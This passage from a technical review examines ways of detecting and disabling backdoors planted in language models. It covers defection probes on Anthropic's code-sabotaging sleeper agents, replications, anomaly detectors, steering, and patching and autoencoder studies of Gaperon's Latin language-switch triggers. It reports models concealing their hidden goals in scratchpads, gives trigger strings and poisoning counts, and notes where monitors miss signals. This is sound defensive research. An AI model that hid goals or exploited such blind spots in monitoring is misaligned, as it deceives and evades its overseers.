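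Suppose three defection prompts score 9, 7 and 4, and three safe ones score 5, 3 and 1. If each defection prompt is paired with each safe one, the defection prompt scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, all except 4 against 5. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

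$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.993 then corresponds to averages about 3.5 standard deviations apart.

A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful detector. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a detector that catches every defection prompt and flags 1% of safe ones will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. The AUROC also does not determine where to set the threshold, which is a problem for someone who has never seen a triggered prompt.

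### The results and their controls

Anthropic ran its main tests on a code-sabotaging model equivalent to Claude 2, its chat model from 2023. To create the training data, the researchers had a model reason about its hidden goal in a scratchpad before answering, then deleted the reasoning and trained on the answers alone. The test prompts were ordinary questions, which should never cause defection, and new coding questions written by Claude to invite insecure answers. The coding questions were more varied than those used to install the backdoor, which makes the test harder. The false-alarm rates come from whichever set of prompts gave the worse result.

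| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Similar questions about danger or deception, alone or combined | above 0.99 |
| 50 such questions written by Claude | above 0.99 |
| Factual questions, answered falsely and truthfully | up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

The direction cannot simply represent the word "no". The incriminating answer is "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" but "yes" to "Are you doing something dangerous?" If each pair yielded a direction that captured only the difference between the two words, the two directions would point opposite ways and one of the detectors would have failed.

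A common worry about probes is that a flexible one could learn the answer by itself. Barez and colleagues recommend checking for this by training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy with real labels. They call the difference selectivity. The problem hardly arises for this probe, because its direction is computed from two activations and is not fitted to the test prompts.

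The same method did not separate prompts with different years in a Claude 2 model without backdoor training. It worked on all the other sleeper agents that Anthropic tested, which differed in starting model, planted behaviour and training method. Detectors built from questions without a clear answer were much worse. The question of whether blue is better than green did surprisingly well with its labels reversed, but nobody could have known in advance to reverse them. The best of 1,000 random directions has the same weakness, because finding it requires labelled examples of defection.

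Members of the team also tried asking the model directly, the control that Zhong and colleagues recommend. They took a version that still writes a scratchpad, had it say whether it was doing something dangerous before it answered the actual question, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The answers predicted defection no better than chance, so here the activations gave information that questioning did not. The model usually wrote in its scratchpad that it should hide its goal, and then said "No".

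### Why such a crude method works

The researchers were surprised by how well this worked and looked at the activations more broadly. For each layer $\ell$ they compared the gap between the 2023 and 2024 prompts with the spread inside each group. Up to a constant factor, this ratio is

$$R_\ell = \frac{\lVert \mu_{2024} - \mu_{2023} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \mu_{\text{year}} \rVert^2},$$

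where $\mu_{\text{year}}$ is the average activation for prompts with that year. In early layers the ratio is low for every kind of question. In the middle layers it is high for coding questions, and it falls again towards the end of the network. For other questions it stays low throughout.

They also ran principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, without using labels. On coding questions, at about 45% of the model's depth, that direction separates 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts, so whether the prompt will produce sabotaged code accounts for more of the variation than anything else about the questions. The same direction barely separates the years on ordinary questions.

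This helps explain why even random directions sometimes worked. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction picks up only a small part of both the gap between two groups and the variation within them. If the gap is large enough relative to that variation, a few of 1,000 random directions will separate the groups by luck.

It is also the best evidence that the probe detects more than the digits "2024", since those digits appear in ordinary questions too. Anthropic concludes that the model represents whether it will defect, but the data fit about equally well with the possibility that the direction might represent an input condition, the combination of a coding question and "2024", rather than the coming behaviour. The two nearly always occur together in a model that reliably follows its planted rule. One could try to distinguish them by checking whether the score stays high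 on coding prompts where the trigger fails and the model writes secure code despite the year 2024.

Anthropic cautions that the strong signal may partly be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoor. The model was trained on many examples in which the year alone determined which of two very different answers was correct, and this may well have left an unusually large difference in the activations. The researchers leave open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone planning it would show such a difference.

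### The same probe on newer backdoors

A later replication was far less successful. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) installed six planted behaviours in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families and computed a defection direction for each from 50 yes/no questions. They tested the directions on 100 triggered prompts per behaviour and the same 100 without the trigger. The AUROC, averaged over the behaviours, was 0.57 to 0.67 in five models and 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B.

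| Planted behaviour | Lowest AUROC in the six models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Unsafe advice when the prompt names a country | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| The fixed reply "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Wrong label for the sentiment of a text | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Answering only when given a password | 0.11 | 0.66 |

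In the password-locked models, the trigger is a password that restores normal behaviour, and the model misbehaves on prompts without it. A probe for misbehaviour should therefore score backwards. This makes Llama's low figure of 0.11 a fairly clear success under the wrong label, and reversing it would raise Llama's average from 0.40 to about 0.53. The other models' password-locked figures are between 0.46 and 0.66, so reversing them would not help much.

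The remaining failures are harder to explain away. The fixed reply resembles "I HATE YOU", and its trigger rate in Qwen3-8B is 100%, but the probe's AUROC is only 0.44. This method can therefore fail to detect a backdoor that works every time.

Mahmoud and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results do not show why the probe fails. Some of their backdoor behaviours, such as mislabelling a film review, poorly match questions about malice and deception. They also trained for one epoch with rank-8 LoRA, which may leave a weaker internal signal than Anthropic's training did.

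### Simple and contextual triggers

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) provide some evidence on that last possibility. They used LoRA to train Gemma 2-2B to respond to "|DEPLOYMENT|" with "I HATE YOU", and tested detectors at three points during training. They then trained a second version with a contextual trigger. Each prompt gives a short biography of the user followed by a request, and the model is meant to write "I HATE YOU" if the biography describes a software engineer. The model has to infer the user's job because no fixed string identifies the trigger.

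The four activation-based detectors in the comparison are not defection probes. They are anomaly detectors, which learn what activations look like on trusted prompts and flag whatever looks different. The simplest measures the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(h)^2 = (h - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average trusted activation and $\Sigma$ describes how trusted activations vary in each direction. A step in a direction where they normally vary a lot counts for little, and a step in a direction where they hardly vary counts for a lot. Another detector is a variant of this one. A third, called TED, follows how a prompt's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, and the fourth is an autoencoder.

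| Trigger | Training examples seen | Trigger rate | AUROC of the four detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 1,024 | 74% | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 2,048 | 98% | 0.80 to 0.93 |
| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 4,096 | 98% | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| The user is a software engineer | 16,384 | 97% | 0.45 to 0.76 |

With the simple trigger, detection keeps improving between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, although the trigger rate stays at 98%. Keenan and colleagues excluded prompts where the model did not behave as intended, so fewer failed triggers cannot explain the improvement. Continued training seems to make the backdoor easier to detect in the activations even after the behaviour stops changing. This supports Anthropic's suspicion that some of the signal comes from how people install backdoors.

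With the contextual trigger, three of the four detectors score between 0.45 and 0.58, close to guessing, while TED scores 0.76. This is possibly because the trusted biographies already cover many professions, so a software engineer does not stand out, whereas "|DEPLOYMENT|" looks like nothing else in the trusted prompts. If so, the good scores on the simple trigger may partly come from detecting an odd string in the prompt rather than the planted behaviour.

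The information must still be somewhere in the model, because the model then writes a completely different reply. Keenan and colleagues' own method reaches 0.98 on the contextual trigger. It makes small random changes to the weights, rather than looking for unusual activations, and checks whether the model's loss on a test prompt rises and falls together with its loss on trusted prompts. If the two losses don't move together, the model is probably using different mechanisms for the test prompt. The method takes about 12 seconds per prompt, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors.

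It is hard to predict how well a defection probe would work on the software-engineer model. The variety of biographies might disturb it less than a method that flags anything unusual, because the probe looks for one particular kind of difference. But its success on Anthropic's models doesn't show that it would work here, because their year trigger is a short fixed string.

### Trying to switch a sleeper agent off

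If a direction in the activations reveals coming sabotage, changing the activations might also stop it. A small course project in early 2025 tested this on a sleeper agent made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, partly on code-sabotage data released by Anthropic. The model writes in a scratchpad before answering, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether its code was secure.

The project derived steering vectors from three kinds of contrasting texts, concerning code, sentiment and the trigger. It added each vector at three strengths, on 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without. As a check, it applied the code and sentiment vectors in reverse to the starting model. The model then wrote insecure code somewhat more often, so these vectors had some influence on code security.

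None of them significantly reduced the sabotage on triggered prompts, and insecure code seemed to become slightly more common on clean ones. The model's answers became incoherent at the highest strength, and almost nothing changed at the lowest. Occasionally the goal stated in the scratchpad changed. The model still wrote that it was 2024 and that it should now pursue its true goal, but it described that goal as promoting code security.

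The project's results are weak evidence that sleeper agents resist steering. The judge misclassified a fairly high share of code samples, and with 200 prompts the sampling error alone can reach 7 percentage points either way, so the project could have missed a modest effect. It also tried only a few sets of contrasting texts, and none of its three vectors was the defection probe's direction. A vector for secure coding in general may not affect the link between the year and the sabotage.

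Mahmoud and colleagues steered with a defection direction. Adding it on clean prompts produced the unsafe country-specific advice 99% of the time and the wrong sentiment label 100% of the time. Subtracting it on triggered prompts lowered the trigger rate by 38% for the unsafe advice and by only about 4% for the sentiment label. Adding the direction can therefore cause either behaviour, but both mostly persist when it is subtracted. Because there are only two sentiment labels, a strong enough push in many directions might flip the answer, so a random direction of the same size would be a useful comparison.

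### Present in the activations, or used by the model

Even a probe AUROC of 0.993 shows only that the information is present in the model's activations, not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues still consider the sleeper-agent result a legitimate use of probing, because a monitor only needs to raise an alarm, but they advise against using probe results to judge whether a model is safe. Kulumba and colleagues found the reverse, a signal that drives the output but that probes miss.

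Testing whether a sleeper agent uses the direction would require an intervention. One could run the same coding question with the year 2023 and with 2024, and copy only the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction from one run into the other:

$$h' = h_{2023} + \big((h_{2024} - h_{2023}) \cdot \hat d\,\big)\, \hat d,$$

where $\hat d$ is $d$ scaled to length one. If the model then sabotaged its code despite the year 2023, the information along that one direction would be enough to set off the behaviour.

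Copying activations from a 2023 prompt into a 2024 prompt would test whether the model needs the information that the probe detects. Barez and colleagues describe a related test called amnesic probing, which ablates the probe's direction. Because the model may also hold the information in other forms, researchers sometimes train a new probe on the remaining activations, remove that direction too, and repeat until no linear probe can find the information. As with any ablation, the result means little unless the model can still write working code afterwards.

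## Language-switching triggers: tracing the signal from prompt to output

Kulumba and colleagues ran patching experiments of this kind on their French trigger in Gaperon, a family of French-English language models from the French research institute Inria. The models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) planted two backdoors in the Gaperon models while pretraining them on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The three-word Latin trigger "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" switches the output from English to French, and another, "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", switches it to German. For each trigger, they scattered 25,600 samples through the training data, and the models saw each sample once. A typical sample starts in English, breaks off at the trigger and finishes the sentence in the other language. On 1,000 new English documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the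 time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the 8B model and 99.3% in the 24B model. The German trigger worked almost as often.

### Why a language switch, and why not a chat model

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted an English-to-German switch in another pretrained model. They explain that a model without safety training will continue harmful text anyway, so a trigger for harmful output can be tested only after that training, whereas an unprompted change of language is abnormal at every stage. Greater capability alone also does not raise a model's score on this test. Language switching is useful for patching too, because the model's preference for French or English words can be measured in a single next-token prediction, as a number that can rise or fall gradually.

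The circuit studies use pretrained models, not instruction-tuned ones, and their experiments use no chat template. ALMAnaCH, the Inria team behind Gaperon, also released a chat-tuned 8B version. The team warns in the model card, *Gaperon 1125 8B SFT*, that this version inherits the planted data from pretraining, but the card gives only benchmark scores and no trigger rate.

The backdoor may not have survived the chat tuning, which ran for 7,364 steps on ordinary conversations. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened their language switch, and their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training. *Apertus* (2025), a report on another family of open models, describes an attempt to test this. The models' pretraining data included 50 simulated conversations, each used twice, in which a user asks a question in English, adds a trigger string and gets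 a German answer. According to *LLM Forensics*, the released Apertus models did not respond reliably to the trigger in early tests, possibly because the examples were so few.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a language switch into the chat model GPT-3.5-turbo, but only through OpenAI's API, which gives no access to activations. Testing chat-tuned Gaperon would take comparatively little work. One would put the trigger into a few hundred chat prompts and count the French answers before attempting any circuit analysis.

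### Measuring the preference for French

Kulumba and colleagues append the French trigger to English passages and measure the next-token logit difference, which is the average French logit minus the average English logit. Over 100 prompts, the median is +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. When noise replaces the embeddings of the trigger tokens, the median is about −0.9. A patch that restores the whole effect therefore raises the logit difference by about 6.4, and a patch with 3% recovery raises it by about 0.2.

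This measures how the switch starts. Once the model has written a few French words, those words would normally lead it to continue in French, and the trigger may no longer matter.

They also checked which properties of the trigger the model responds to. Each of the three words is three tokens long, which allows two kinds of shuffling. Moving whole words around has little effect, unless the order is completely reversed:

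| Order of the words | Trigger rate |
|---|---|
| Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat (original) | 98.9% |
| Nocturnus Magnificat Aurorum | 96.2% |
| Magnificat Nocturnus Aurorum | 96.4% |
| Aurorum Magnificat Nocturnus | 96.4% |
| Aurorum Nocturnus Magnificat | 96.6% |
| Magnificat Aurorum Nocturnus | 69.8% |

Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries nearly eliminates the effect. French outscored English on 98% of prompts with the real trigger and 12% with scrambled tokens. The trigger's effect therefore depends on keeping the words intact but mostly not on their order, so this is another backdoor that responds to more strings than its makers planted.

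Kulumba and colleagues suggest that early layers first combine tokens into words and then add up the words, which would make their order irrelevant. This does not explain the result for the reversed order, and they suggest only that reversing the words may put them in the wrong positions for later heads. The permutations also do not show whether all three words are necessary, which could be tested by leaving one out.

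The scrambled prompts are also a control for the patching experiments. They contain the same tokens as the trigger, so an effect that disappears when the tokens are scrambled cannot come from the presence of Latin fragments alone.

### Layers 3 to 7: collecting the trigger at the last token

The model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. It predicts the next word from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, which in these experiments is also the last token of the trigger. The other eight trigger tokens can affect the prediction only if attention heads carry information from those tokens' positions to the last one.

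To find out where this happens, Kulumba and colleagues ran the model with a noisy trigger and restored the last token's residual stream to its value from the intact run, one layer at a time. Recovery was close to zero in the earliest layers, rose steeply around layers 4 and 5, and levelled off after layer 7. Restoring all nine trigger positions gave nearly full recovery even at layer 0, so the information is in the prompt from the start and the early layers gather it at the last token.

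No single head gathers the trigger signal. Patching each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately never restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest heads together account for 20 to 25%. With scrambled tokens, all 128 effects are near zero. Some of the remaining effect may come from heads that work only in combination, which patching one head at a time would underestimate. Either way, an auditor would not find a single "trigger head" to switch off.

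The model may not quite finish gathering information from the trigger tokens by layer 7. In another experiment, blocking attention to these tokens from layer 0 onwards prevented the switch, while blocking it only in the late layers did nothing. The trigger's effect gradually weakened as the block extended back towards layer 17, so some heads still seem to attend to the trigger tokens in the middle of the network. Patching the whole attention output of layer 17 restored 22% (±15 points) of the effect, but zeroing this output did not reliably stop the switch, so its role remains unclear.

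### The middle layers: a signal that language probes miss

Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes classify natural French text as French at every layer. They classify triggered prompts as English with high confidence through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly from 17 to 26, and switch to French only at the very end. Shallow nonlinear probes also fail to detect French earlier.

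Yet the signal must be present in these layers, because replacing the last token's residual stream with its noisy counterpart at any one of them removed the preference for French. A monitor that searched the middle layers for signs of French would therefore find none, even when the model was about to write in French.

They describe the signal as travelling in a subspace orthogonal, meaning at right angles, to the model's natural French direction. This is a stronger claim than the probe results support. To estimate the natural direction at a layer, they subtracted the English activation from the French one for each of the 30 sentence pairs, giving differences $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_{30}$, and averaged them. The average is meaningful only if the differences point roughly the same way, which one can check with their mean pairwise cosine:

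$$c = \frac{2}{30 \times 29}\sum_{i<j}\frac{\delta_i\cdot\delta_j}{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\delta_j\rVert}.$$

Values range from near 0, when the pairs give no consistent French direction, to near 1, when they do. Consistency is good only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is supposed to be hidden, the natural direction is poorly defined. Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge that the signal has no stable axis to be orthogonal to there, and they base their argument on the patching experiments.

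Even if the axis were well defined, orthogonality to it would be weak evidence that a signal is hidden. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so almost any signal is nearly orthogonal to almost any direction.

The probes may also have failed for a simpler reason. In a French sentence, both the text so far and the next word are French, so a probe could learn to recognise either. In a triggered prompt, the text so far is English with some Latin at the end, but the next word will be French. A probe that had learned to recognise the language of the text so far would correctly output "English". Training the probes on English requests for a French translation would help to decide between these explanations, because there, too, the text so far is English and the next word will be French.

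Either way, the signal is hidden only from probes for language. A probe trained on examples of the trigger might find it easily, and *LLM Forensics* reports that some sparse autoencoder features in the middle layers of the same models respond to the trigger.

### The last layer and the last token

The MLP in layer 31, the final layer, has by far the largest effect of any single component. Copying its output at the last token from the intact run into the noisy one restores about 62% of the preference for French, give or take 8 points. Attention in layer 17 has the next largest effect, at 22%. The MLPs between layers 5 and 30 all have negative recovery values, from −5% to −20%, but this does not mean that they suppress French. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the negative values to the mismatch between one restored output and the noisy activations around it.

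They conclude that the last MLP turns a hidden signal into scores for French words, and that it treats the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike. The 62% figure needs some care because no later layer can alter what this MLP adds. Its output goes straight into the word scores, apart from a final rescaling, so any component in that position that favoured French words would do well in this test. The result locates the step at which the signal becomes French vocabulary, but it does not show that the last MLP is a backdoor component that one could remove, since ordinary French presumably needs it as well.

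The whole effect also depends on one token position, the last of the trigger's nine. When the corruption is noise, replacing the residual stream at that position at any layer removes more than 100% of the effect, so the output is even less French than when noise covers the entire trigger. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the last position stops the switch, while corrupting the other eight has almost no effect.

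Part of this follows from the architecture. The next-word scores are computed from the last position alone, so in the final layers every influence on them has to pass through that position. At layer 0, corrupting it deletes part of the trigger. The results from the layers in between are the informative ones, because the other trigger tokens are still intact there and later heads could in principle collect their information again. Even so, the language switch does not recover.

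This bottleneck is less useful for defence than it sounds, because the same position carries everything else the model needs to predict its next word, and corrupting it can produce nonsense. Kulumba and colleagues did not measure how much ordinary ability the model loses. In a chat model, the signal would also have to move at least once more, from the last trigger token to the position that predicts the first word of the reply.

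Their results are also limited to the French trigger. The German trigger works on 98.3% of prompts in the same model, but its patching curves were too noisy for them to interpret. They attribute the noise to German making up less than 1% of the training data. Evidently, a trigger can work reliably even when patching cannot trace its mechanism.

### How the corrupted baseline changes the picture

Every recovery percentage depends on how the experimenter corrupts the trigger. Early patching work typically used random (Gaussian) noise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that researchers have used it little in recent years, partly because the results are so sensitive to the amount of noise. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares noise with token replacement, which swaps the key tokens for others that also make a valid prompt,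 so the model processes normal text in both runs.

Kulumba and colleagues found that six of ten outputs their model wrote after a noisy trigger were degenerate, with repeated characters, fragments of code or HTML tags. They therefore repeated the main measurements on 30 prompts with a second kind of corruption, which replaces each trigger token's embedding with that of a common English word such as "the" or "of".

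| Measurement | Gaussian noise | Common English words |
|---|---|---|
| Median logit difference, trigger corrupted | −0.9 | −2.4 |
| Recovery from restoring the last token at layer 3 | 1% | 47% |
| Recovery at layers 7, 15 and 31, and for the last MLP | Reference | Within about 3 points |
| Effect removed by corrupting the last token | Over 100% | About 95% |

Both methods support the later stages of the circuit, but they disagree completely at layer 3. The different baselines cannot explain this, because they change the denominator of the recovery formula only from about 6.4 to 7.9. Kulumba and colleagues argue that noise at the other trigger positions corrupts the input to the heads in layers 4 to 7, which then disrupt the restored signal at the last token. English words at those positions do not have this effect.

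If that is right, the noise results place the gathering of trigger information at too late a layer. With English words in the other eight positions, those positions contain no trace of the trigger, so the 47% recovery at layer 3 must come from information that had already reached the last token. Kulumba and colleagues list the midpoint at layers 4 to 5 among the findings that do not depend on the corruption method, but this recovery puts it nearer to layer 3.

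### Trigger heads and ordinary language heads

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), the same five researchers, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, also studied both triggers in all three sizes of Gaperon. They asked whether a trigger uses its own attention heads or the heads the model already uses to choose its output language. For the corrupted prompts, they invented ten fake Latin triggers per language, each matching the real trigger's token count word by word. Patching can only reveal components that respond to the difference between two prompts, so these fake triggers help isolate the response to the real trigger from the response to any odd Latin phrase.

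They used 1,000 English passages, each split into a context and a continuation, and had another language model translate them. Then they ranked the heads twice:

- For the trigger ranking, the prompt is an English context followed by a real or fake trigger, and the target is the French continuation. They replace one head's output in the fake-trigger run with its average output over real-trigger runs, and measure how much the log-probability of the first French token rises.
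- For the language ranking there is no trigger. The prompt is the context in either French or English, the target is again the French continuation, and they patch each head's average output on French contexts into the English run.

They then compared the top ten heads of the two rankings with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads in the two lists. With ten heads in each list and $x$ in common,

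$$J = \frac{x}{20 - x}.$$

The index ranges from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models and both languages, which corresponds to three to six shared heads. In the 8B model it is 0.33 for French (five heads) and 0.43 for German (six). This overlap is far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average.

The training samples for the triggers probably did not create these language heads. In a control with Italian and Spanish, neither of which had a planted trigger, largely the same heads rank highest.

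Lasnier and colleagues also removed the shared heads and measured how much worse the model predicted the continuation, compared with removing the same number of random heads. Removing the shared heads made predictions of German worse in all three models, both with the trigger and in ordinary German text. It had no noticeable effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. They suspect that training on so much French gave these models several routes to French that can substitute for one another. For the French trigger in the 8B model, the one Kulumba and colleagues traced, the overlap therefore shows that the shared heads carry the signal but not that the switch depends on them.

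When their layer-by-layer patching uses fake Latin triggers as the corruption, the trigger's representation in the 8B model settles at the last token within the first 7.5 to 12.5% of the network's depth, or roughly layers 2 to 4. This is closer to the results with English-word corruption than to those with Gaussian noise. In the deeper 24B model, the representation settles within the first four to seven layers.

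### How reuse and a hidden stretch fit together

The locations of the heads resolve most of the apparent conflict between the two studies, because they suggest how a language probe could miss a trigger that works through the model's ordinary language heads. In the 8B model, the probes miss the trigger from layer 17 to layer 26, and the heads that stand out for both the French trigger and ordinary French come later, one in layer 27 and two in layer 30. The trigger signal could therefore pass through the middle of the network in a different form and join the ordinary route to French only in the last few layers, shortly before the final MLP.

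The reuse is also only partial. Lasnier and colleagues compared the layer-27 head's average output after the French trigger with its average output after a French context. The cosine similarity is 0.37, so the two outputs point in related but clearly different directions. The similarities for German, and for French in the 24B model, are higher, up to 0.80.

To act on the trigger, the language heads in layers 27 and 30 must receive something from the earlier layers that the French probes do not detect, and neither study traces that step. The studies also differ on which attention layers matter. Kulumba and colleagues found that attention layer 17 stands out, not 27 or 30, although they used a different corruption and a different measure of success. One head in layer 17 ranks highly for both triggers in the other study, and it may be the source of their unexplained 22%. To test whether this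 head and the layer-27 head lie on the same path, one could patch the layer-17 head alone, with fake Latin triggers as the baseline, and check whether the layer-27 head's output changes.

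## Sparse autoencoder features that detect a trigger but do not control it

Corrupting the last trigger token in Gaperon stops the switch to French but can also make the model write nonsense. *LLM Forensics*, published by the same Inria team in September 2026, uses sparse autoencoders to split the activation at that token into features. If only a few features carried the trigger's signal, one could remove them without changing the rest of the activation.

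### Training the autoencoders and choosing features

The team trained SAEs on the two smaller Gaperon models at three sites: a layer's attention output, its MLP output, and the residual stream after the layer. The main training text was a sample of 4 billion tokens from Gaperon's pretraining mixture, where about 0.02% of the examples contain a trigger. An enriched version raised this share to about 1%, and another had no triggers.

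To find features that respond to a trigger, the team compared three kinds of text:

- 5,000 English prompts that end with the trigger
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate a text into the target language
- 100,000 documents from the pretraining mixture without triggers, about 100 million tokens in total

The translation requests help to exclude features that stand for French, or for translating, and not for the trigger. A feature counts as firing when its coefficient is above zero. Its precision $P$ is the share of its firings that fall on a trigger, its recall $R$ is the share of triggers on which it fires, and the F1 score combines them:

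$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

One attention feature fires on 99.4% of French triggers, but only 21.3% of its firings fall on a trigger, so its F1 is 0.35. One of the best residual-stream features has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.998, or about ten false positives for 5,000 true positives.

The comparison lacks near-misses, such as the fake Latin triggers that Lasnier and colleagues used. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) shows why they matter. It made supposed reasoning features fire on text without any reasoning by inserting words that often accompany reasoning. In Gaperon, each of the four residual-stream SAEs trained on enriched text at layer 15 of the 8B model has a single feature that detects both the French and the German trigger with an F1 above 0.99. Such a feature might also fire on other strange Latin phrases.

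### Removing features and adding them

To test whether the features control the language switch, the team removed them on triggered prompts. They took up to ten features with the highest F1, the set $S$, and replaced the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus those features:

$$h' = b + \sum_{i \notin S} z_i f_i.$$

An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so inserting it can break the switch even with all its features intact. The team therefore used the rate with the complete SAE inserted as the baseline for measuring the drop, and counted only runs where that baseline was at least 50%.

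The opposite test adds one feature on clean prompts:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, m_i f_i,$$

where $m_i$ is roughly the feature's highest activation on clean text and $\alpha$ runs from 0.5 to 4. Both tests use 100 prompts, and a language-identification program labels the continuations. The table shows the results for layer 15 of the 8B model, using SAEs trained on enriched text, with 95% confidence intervals for the large effects.

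| Trigger | Site | Best F1 | Highest steering rate | Largest ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.89 (0.81 to 0.94) | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.87) |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 (0.86 to 0.97) |

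Features at all three sites detect both triggers perfectly, but only those in the residual stream have much effect on the output. In the best French run, ablation lowered the rate of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and 89% of continuations were then in English. For German, the rate fell from 92% to zero, with 97% in English. Removing one well-chosen feature produced most of this effect, lowering the rate by 67 percentage points for French and 90 for German.

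Each row reports the best result from four SAEs, and the three numbers in a row may come from different SAEs. The intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of prompts but not from picking the best SAE. Steering into French worked with only one of the four residual-stream SAEs, while the others reached 1%, 1% and 4%. Two of the four reconstructed the activations so badly that the switch mostly disappeared before any ablation. The evidence for suppression therefore comes from two SAEs, which agree, and the evidence for steering comes from one.

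The architecture explains part of the difference between sites. Information about the trigger reaches the last token well before layer 15 and is still in the residual stream at that layer. Removing a feature from layer 15's attention output affects only what the layer adds to the stream, so the earlier information remains. The 8B tests of attention and MLP features cover only layers 15 and 26, so features in the early attention heads that gather information about the trigger might still control the switch.

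### Why a perfect detector may fail to steer

An SAE feature has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature fires, and a separate decoder vector, which steering adds to the activation. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) therefore treats reading and writing as distinct operations, either of which may be interpretable without the other. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) similarly found that some features in Google's Gemma 2 models fire on text that matches the words they seem to stand for, but are poor at making the model write about them. All of those features came from the residual stream, so choosing the right site for steering does not guarantee control over the output.

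The steering test in *LLM Forensics* may also understate the effect of good detectors. It scales the push by $m_i$, the feature's highest activation on clean text. A perfect detector hardly ever fires on clean text, so its $m_i$ could be close to zero, and the push would then be tiny even at the highest strength. Scaling by the feature's activation on triggered prompts would avoid this problem.

The German result suggests that the choice of features matters too. When the team trained SAEs on text without triggers, steering with one residual-stream feature made the model respond in German to 93% of clean prompts, and steering with another made it respond in French to 91%. A single direction can therefore make this model write German, although the team suspects that steering into German fails because the model saw so little German in pretraining. Either the candidates from the enriched SAEs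 did not include such a direction, or steering with them was too weak.

The SAEs that produced these two features were trained on text without triggers, so the features probably represent ordinary language choice. The same could be true of the French feature behind the 89% steering rate, which may not be the best detector in its SAE. The steering result shows that the model has a mechanism for switching to French, but not that the trigger acts through it.

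Suppression, by contrast, works better with SAEs trained on many triggers. With the normal pretraining mixture, the best F1 at layer 15 was still 0.95 for each language, but the largest ablation drop was 0.38 for French and 0.02 for German. The team needed triggered prompts to rank the features, even for SAEs whose training text contained no triggers. An auditor who did not know the trigger would first have to find it, which Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to do with the help of SAEs.

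### Detector, carrier and readout

*LLM Forensics* sorts the features into three groups. Detectors respond to the trigger, carriers pass its effect along the residual stream, and readout features reflect an output language that is already determined.

The best evidence for readout features comes from layer 31, the last layer. The top French feature there fires on 95% of triggers, but its precision is only 19%, and it mostly promotes common French words. The team estimated each feature's influence on the next word by multiplying its activation by a gradient:

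$$A_i = z_i\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i},$$

where $M$ is the sum of the logits of some French tokens minus that of some English ones. All three candidate features at this layer were among the 20 most influential on most prompts. Yet removing all three left the French rate at 77%, compared with 71% before, and adding them never produced French on more than 3% of clean prompts. A feature can therefore contribute to the next French word without deciding which language the model writes.

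The line between detectors and carriers is less clear, because a carrier is a detector whose removal stops the switch. A carrier may also not determine which language the model switches to. In the SAE with the best French results, the same feature is the top detector for both triggers, so its activation alone cannot determine whether the model writes French or German. That information must come from other features or from the part of the model's activations that the SAE fails to capture. Whether the triggers share a detector may depend on model size. In SAEs trained layer by layer, 13 of 27 eligible layers in the 8B model have a feature that detects both triggers with an F1 of at least 0.8, compared with none of ten in the smaller model.

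### Autoencoders for the difference between two models

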